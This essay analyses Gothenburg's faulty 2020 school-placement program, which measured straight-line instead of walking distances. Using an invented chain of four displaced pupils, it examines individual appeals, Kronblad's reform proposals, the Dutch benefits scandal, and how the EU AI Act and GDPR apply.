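A parent who proves that the program measured distance wrongly usually gets only her own child's placement corrected. Kronblad writes in her article for FEPS that "systematic errors can never be corrected by individual redress". One reason is that the decision a person receives may be wrong because of another faulty decision several steps away, which that person can't see.

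### A chain of displaced pupils

In this invented example, four children are about to start year 7, and four schools have one free place each. If two children want the same place, the one who lives nearer gets it, and the other gets their second choice unless someone nearer wants that too. Adam lives across the river from North School.

| Child | First choice (straight line / on foot) | Second choice (straight line / on foot) | Place by walking distance | Place by straight line |
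|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | North (1.0 / 7.0 km) | Hill (1.2 / 1.5 km) | Hill | North |
| Bea | North (1.2 / 1.4 km) | Mill (1.5 / 1.8 km) | North | Mill |
| Carl | Mill (1.7 / 2.0 km) | Park (1.6 / 1.9 km) | Mill | Park |
| Dana | Park (1.8 / 2.1 km) | Hill (2.9 / 3.4 km) | Park | Hill |

If places are assigned by walking distance, Adam gets his second choice and the other three children get their first. If distance is measured in a straight line, Adam is 200 metres nearer to North than Bea is, so he gets her place. Bea then takes Mill from Carl, Carl takes Park from Dana, and Dana goes to Hill. All the straight-line distances are too short, but only Adam's changes the order at any school. That one distance moves each of the four children to a different school, and three of them lose their first choice.

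If Dana appeals, the city can show that Park went to Carl, who also lives nearer on foot, so the decision about her looks correct. Carl should never have needed a place at Park, but Dana could discover this only by tracing the chain back through Bea to Adam. Bea is the only child who lost a place to someone with a longer walk.

Kronblad writes that every error in Gothenburg was multiplied several times over. This is plausible where schools are full, because a wrongly placed child can displace another, and the chain stops only when a displaced child reaches a school with room. But she gives no figures for the length of these chains.

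An individual appeal can lead the city to correct other placements too. Suppose Bea wins a place at North on appeal and the city lets Adam keep his. North now needs one extra place, but Bea's place at Mill is free. If the city offers the Mill place to Carl, and then Carl's place at Park to Dana, the one extra place at North is enough to correct the whole chain of placements. If the city instead gives the Mill place to another family that has asked to change school, Carl and Dana stay where they are.

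### What the city corrected in 2020

Gothenburg corrected some decisions that nobody had appealed. Less than three weeks after publishing the placements, it began sending new offers to about 70 pupils in year 4. Staff had looked for children who had been placed in a school that was too far away and that their family had not asked for. According to Göteborgs Stad, they included families who had not appealed so that the treatment would be equal and legally secure. Offers for the other years followed, mainly for the preschool class and year 7. Parents could take the new place or keep the old one, and no child lost a place they wanted to keep. According to Kronblad in Vinge and Fjaestad, 450 children received offers in all.

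So an authority can repair many decisions at once without a court order. But the city searched for breaches of its distance limits, which were only one consequence of the faulty measurement. That search would have missed all four children in the example. Adam had asked for North, and even his seven-kilometre walk was within the year 7 limit of about eight. The other three had much shorter journeys. The roughly 700 pupils whom Kronblad counts as never corrected presumably included many like these four.

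To find Dana, the city would have had to rerun the allocation with walking distances and compare the two lists. It had the program and the data to do this. The comparison would have been imperfect because officials had changed some placements by hand and families had moved or changed their minds, but it would have given the city a list of children to contact. Offering them all better places without moving anyone else would have been harder because popular schools would have needed spare places.

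Göteborgs Stad's *Nya regler för skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola* (2020) describes two rule changes for the next round that would have mattered to these children. The limit for years 7 to 9 fell from about eight kilometres to six. When a school had too many applicants, priority went to the child who would otherwise have the longest journey to another school, rather than the one who lived nearest. The rules took effect in January 2021. A pupil placed seven kilometres away in 2020 therefore missed the first correction, but would have had a right to a nearer school if she had started a year later.

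### What individual cases can change

In the 2024 round, the city still measured all distances along the route to school, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Nu kan vårdnadshavare önska förskoleklass och grundskola för hösten 2024*. But the round had a new fault, because the city put "guarantee" places ahead of siblings without any support in its own rules. The two families who won on this point in June 2024 had each challenged only their own child's placement.

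Their victories were narrow. In one case, Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg (2024) refused to consider a mother's request for a place at a named school, because in a legality review it can only annul a decision, and the city then had to decide again. The judgments also came three months after the placements, when the three-week appeal period had ended. Göteborgs Stad's *Beslut om skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola 2024* (2024) reports that 9,980 pupils had parents who could state a wish that year. Any of them who had lost a place at a sibling's school in the same way, and had not appealed, could not use the judgments.

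In August 2024 the national education appeals board also faulted Gothenburg's placement rules. The board acts only on appeals, so an individual appeal must have led to the criticism. The school committee adopted a revised rulebook on 22 October (Göteborgs Stad, 2024). The new rules help children in later rounds, but the board could change only the placements appealed to it. A family that had accepted its placement decision in March would therefore have benefited only if the city had voluntarily reopened the case.

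Kronblad's "never" is therefore too strong if it means that individual cases can't correct a system, because they can expose a bad rule and lead a city to replace it. But she is right that an individual ruling leaves the decisions already made in place for everyone who didn't appeal.

Swedish law also divides these cases between two bodies. If a city rejects a family's choice of school to protect another child's claim to a nearby school, the family appeals to the administrative court. If the city cites serious organisational or financial difficulty, which includes the school being full, the family appeals to the appeals board. In a case from Lund, Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen (2015) called this arrangement unfortunate because the two grounds are closely connected. One fault in a program can produce decisions on both grounds, so neither body sees the whole pattern.

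### The cost of annulling every placement

The complete annulment that Kronblad sought would have covered Dana's case. It would also have cost Adam his place at North, though he had done nothing wrong, and reopened the placements of thousands of children who were content with theirs. Because there are many lawful ways to allocate the same children to the same schools, a new run could even have moved children whom the error had not affected.

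In the Lund case, Sweden's association of local authorities argued that annulling one placement affects other pupils' rights, and that a municipality shouldn't have to move one pupil to make room for another. This argument is strongest once term has begun and children have settled. It is weaker in May, before anyone has started at the new school, but a court can rarely decide that quickly.

The Lund case shows how long a final answer can take. The parents had asked for a place in a preschool class for autumn 2013. Two courts found in their favour, but the municipality appealed again. In September 2015, Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen concluded that the legal ground for the placement had not been met, but struck out the case because the school year had ended 15 months earlier. Its reading of the law guided later courts, including the one that decided the 2024 cases.

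This problem was less serious in Kronblad's case, because a place in year 7 normally lasts three years. Her appeal was still pending in March 2021. An annulment that spring could have given misplaced pupils two years at another school, though they would have had to change schools again.

A court with more options could have avoided some of this. Wenander explains in *Full Judicial Review or Administrative Discretion* that in ordinary administrative appeals, a Swedish court has the same powers as the authority and may change the substance of a decision. It can't do so in a legality review. The most useful order in Gothenburg would have left accepted placements in force and required the city to identify the affected children and offer them places as these became free. Kronblad doesn't spell out such an order, but it would serve her aim better than a complete annulment.

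Group proceedings can't correct every affected decision, because Sweden's 2002 law on them covers only civil disputes in the general courts and certain environmental claims, not cases in the administrative courts. An administrative court can hear similar appeals together, but only for the people who appealed. Families could in theory bring a group claim for damages, since a municipality may be liable for negligence when it exercises public authority. They might recover bus fares, but the claim wouldn't change their children's school places.

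### Repair in the Dutch benefits scandal

Kronblad mentions the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as another injustice that lasted for years. The tax authority wrongly demanded money back from tens of thousands of parents. Johan Hirschfeldt, writing in Vinge and Fjaestad, describes a self-learning system that scored benefit claims for risk and treated foreign citizenship as a risk factor. Officials were supposed to examine the high-risk cases but were not told why the system had selected them. The authority later moved to general recovery of benefits, assuming that 80% of applications were wrong.

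After years of individual disputes, the Dutch government promised each recognised victim a flat payment of 30,000 euros. This let officials pay victims before calculating their losses. They still had to decide which of the nearly 70,000 parents who applied qualified. Parents who had lost more than the flat sum needed an individual assessment, and many waited years for one. Some had lost homes or relationships, which are hard to value in money.

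The Dutch state could at least pay one family without taking money from another, but Gothenburg could not give a child a place at a full school without taking it from another child. For the last children in a chain, free transport or a modest flat payment may have been the only practical remedy once the school year had started.

### Kronblad's proposals

In her chapter and her FEPS article, Kronblad asks for these changes to the law:

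- Courts should be able to examine the legality of the code itself, in addition to particular decisions.
- People should have a fair opportunity for "systematic appeals".
- The burden of proof should be reversed in algorithmic cases.

She and her co-authors also proposed a legal framework for public ADM in their 2024 article in *MIS Quarterly*, an information systems journal. According to the Stockholm School of Economics, the framework contains proactive steps for public institutions, including options for legal recourse. SCDI's *When justice is blind to algorithms*, an announcement from the authors' research centre, presents it as a guide to how the public sector should use ADM. Kronblad refers to it in her chapter as a way to improve legal certainty.

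Her proposal for reviewing code is the most distinctive, and existing law already comes close to it. In *Remissyttrande över betänkandet En mer likvärdig skola* (November 2020), Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg, the court that had heard her case, commented on a government inquiry into school choice. The inquiry had proposed abolishing appeals against placements and having the National Agency for Education examine each municipality's selection criteria. The court wrote that a municipality's decision on such criteria could probably also be tested in a legality review. It added that one proposed criterion, a quota, would have to be precise enough for an automated system to apply.

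The judges also warned that abolishing appeals would leave a child with no individual review of the right to a school reasonably near home. They doubted that the change would save the courts much, because placement cases were not especially numerous or burdensome.

A review of criteria would not have caught the 2020 fault, however, because the fault lay in the program's settings, not in the published rule. Kronblad is right that something between the general rule and the individual decision goes unreviewed. A simple fix would be to require the responsible committee to adopt the program's main settings in a formal, public decision. Any resident could then challenge the settings under the Local Government Act before the program placed any children.

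The code would also have to be compared with the statute, as well as the city's own rules. In the Lund case, Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen held that a municipality can't give children priority under the rule protecting nearby schooling solely because they live nearest. Gothenburg's 2020 rules still favoured the nearest child. They were not necessarily unlawful, because a municipality has more freedom to choose its criteria when a school is simply full. But even a program that measured every walking route perfectly could have applied the rules to the wrong cases.

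"Systematic appeals" is the least developed of her proposals. She doesn't say who could bring one, whether it would bind people who were content with their decisions, or how a court should divide scarce places afterwards. Whether the remedy helped Dana or only moved the loss to someone else would depend on these details.

### Whether the AI Act would have helped

Kronblad writes that the changes she proposes don't necessarily require more complex regulation of the technology. She mainly wants basic procedural rules and remedies to keep protecting people. She mentions the EU's AI Act only in passing, but it is a good test of this view.

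The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its input how to generate an output. Its recitals exclude systems that automatically follow rules defined solely by people. Gothenburg's program followed fixed rules, so it would very probably fall outside the Act, regardless of the harm it caused.

The same task would fall within the Act if a city used machine learning for it. The Act lists AI systems that assign people to educational institutions as high-risk. A public authority that uses such a system to make or help make decisions about people must tell them so. Article 86 also gives a person the right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

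The Act originally set these rules to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements for uses such as school admissions to December 2027 at the latest. Programs that fall outside the definition will not have to meet these requirements, whichever date applies.

This largely supports Kronblad. The Act regulates a kind of technology, but the parents in Gothenburg needed protection against a kind of decision, whatever technology produced it. Even Article 86 would have given them only an explanation, not a new placement. But she may underrate what such regulation can do at an earlier stage. A duty to tell families about the program would have removed one obstacle in Gothenburg, if it also covered fixed-rule software.

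### What the GDPR already requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) fits the case better because it applies to automated processing of personal data whether or not the software is AI, and it was in force in 2020. Kronblad doesn't discuss it in her chapter or her article.

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. National law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. The SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 concerned a German company that calculated credit scores for lenders. The company said it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The EU Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

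The SCHUFA judgment makes Gothenburg's defence that its program was only a support tool look weaker. If an official approved the program's list without reading it, the list determined the placements at least as much as a credit score determines a loan. The comparison isn't exact, because SCHUFA concerned two separate companies and the court wanted to prevent a gap in protection between them.

The GDPR also requires an organisation to be able to show that it follows the basic data protection principles, including lawful processing. A claimant who relied on this might have persuaded the Swedish court to make the city show that an official had really made the decision. That would have been a limited version of the reversed burden of proof that Kronblad wants, since it would have applied to data protection and not to the Education Act. She would also have had to raise the point before the deadline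 for her grounds.

In February 2025, in the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, the EU court clarified what explanation people can demand of automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract of about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that claims a trade secret must give the material to a court or supervisory authority, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

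A parent with such an account would learn that the program measured distance in a straight line and what distance it had recorded for her child. But an organisation normally has a month to answer a request under the GDPR, and a family has three weeks to challenge a placement, so a lawful answer can arrive after the deadline.

The right to an explanation also covers only a person's own data. Bea's parents could learn enough to suspect that a child from across the river had taken her place. Dana's parents would learn that the city had measured her distance in a straight line, and could check that Carl lived nearer to Park by either method. But they could not find out that she lost her place because of Adam, since his address and wishes are his personal data. Only the city could tell them, or a court that ordered the city to rerun the allocation.
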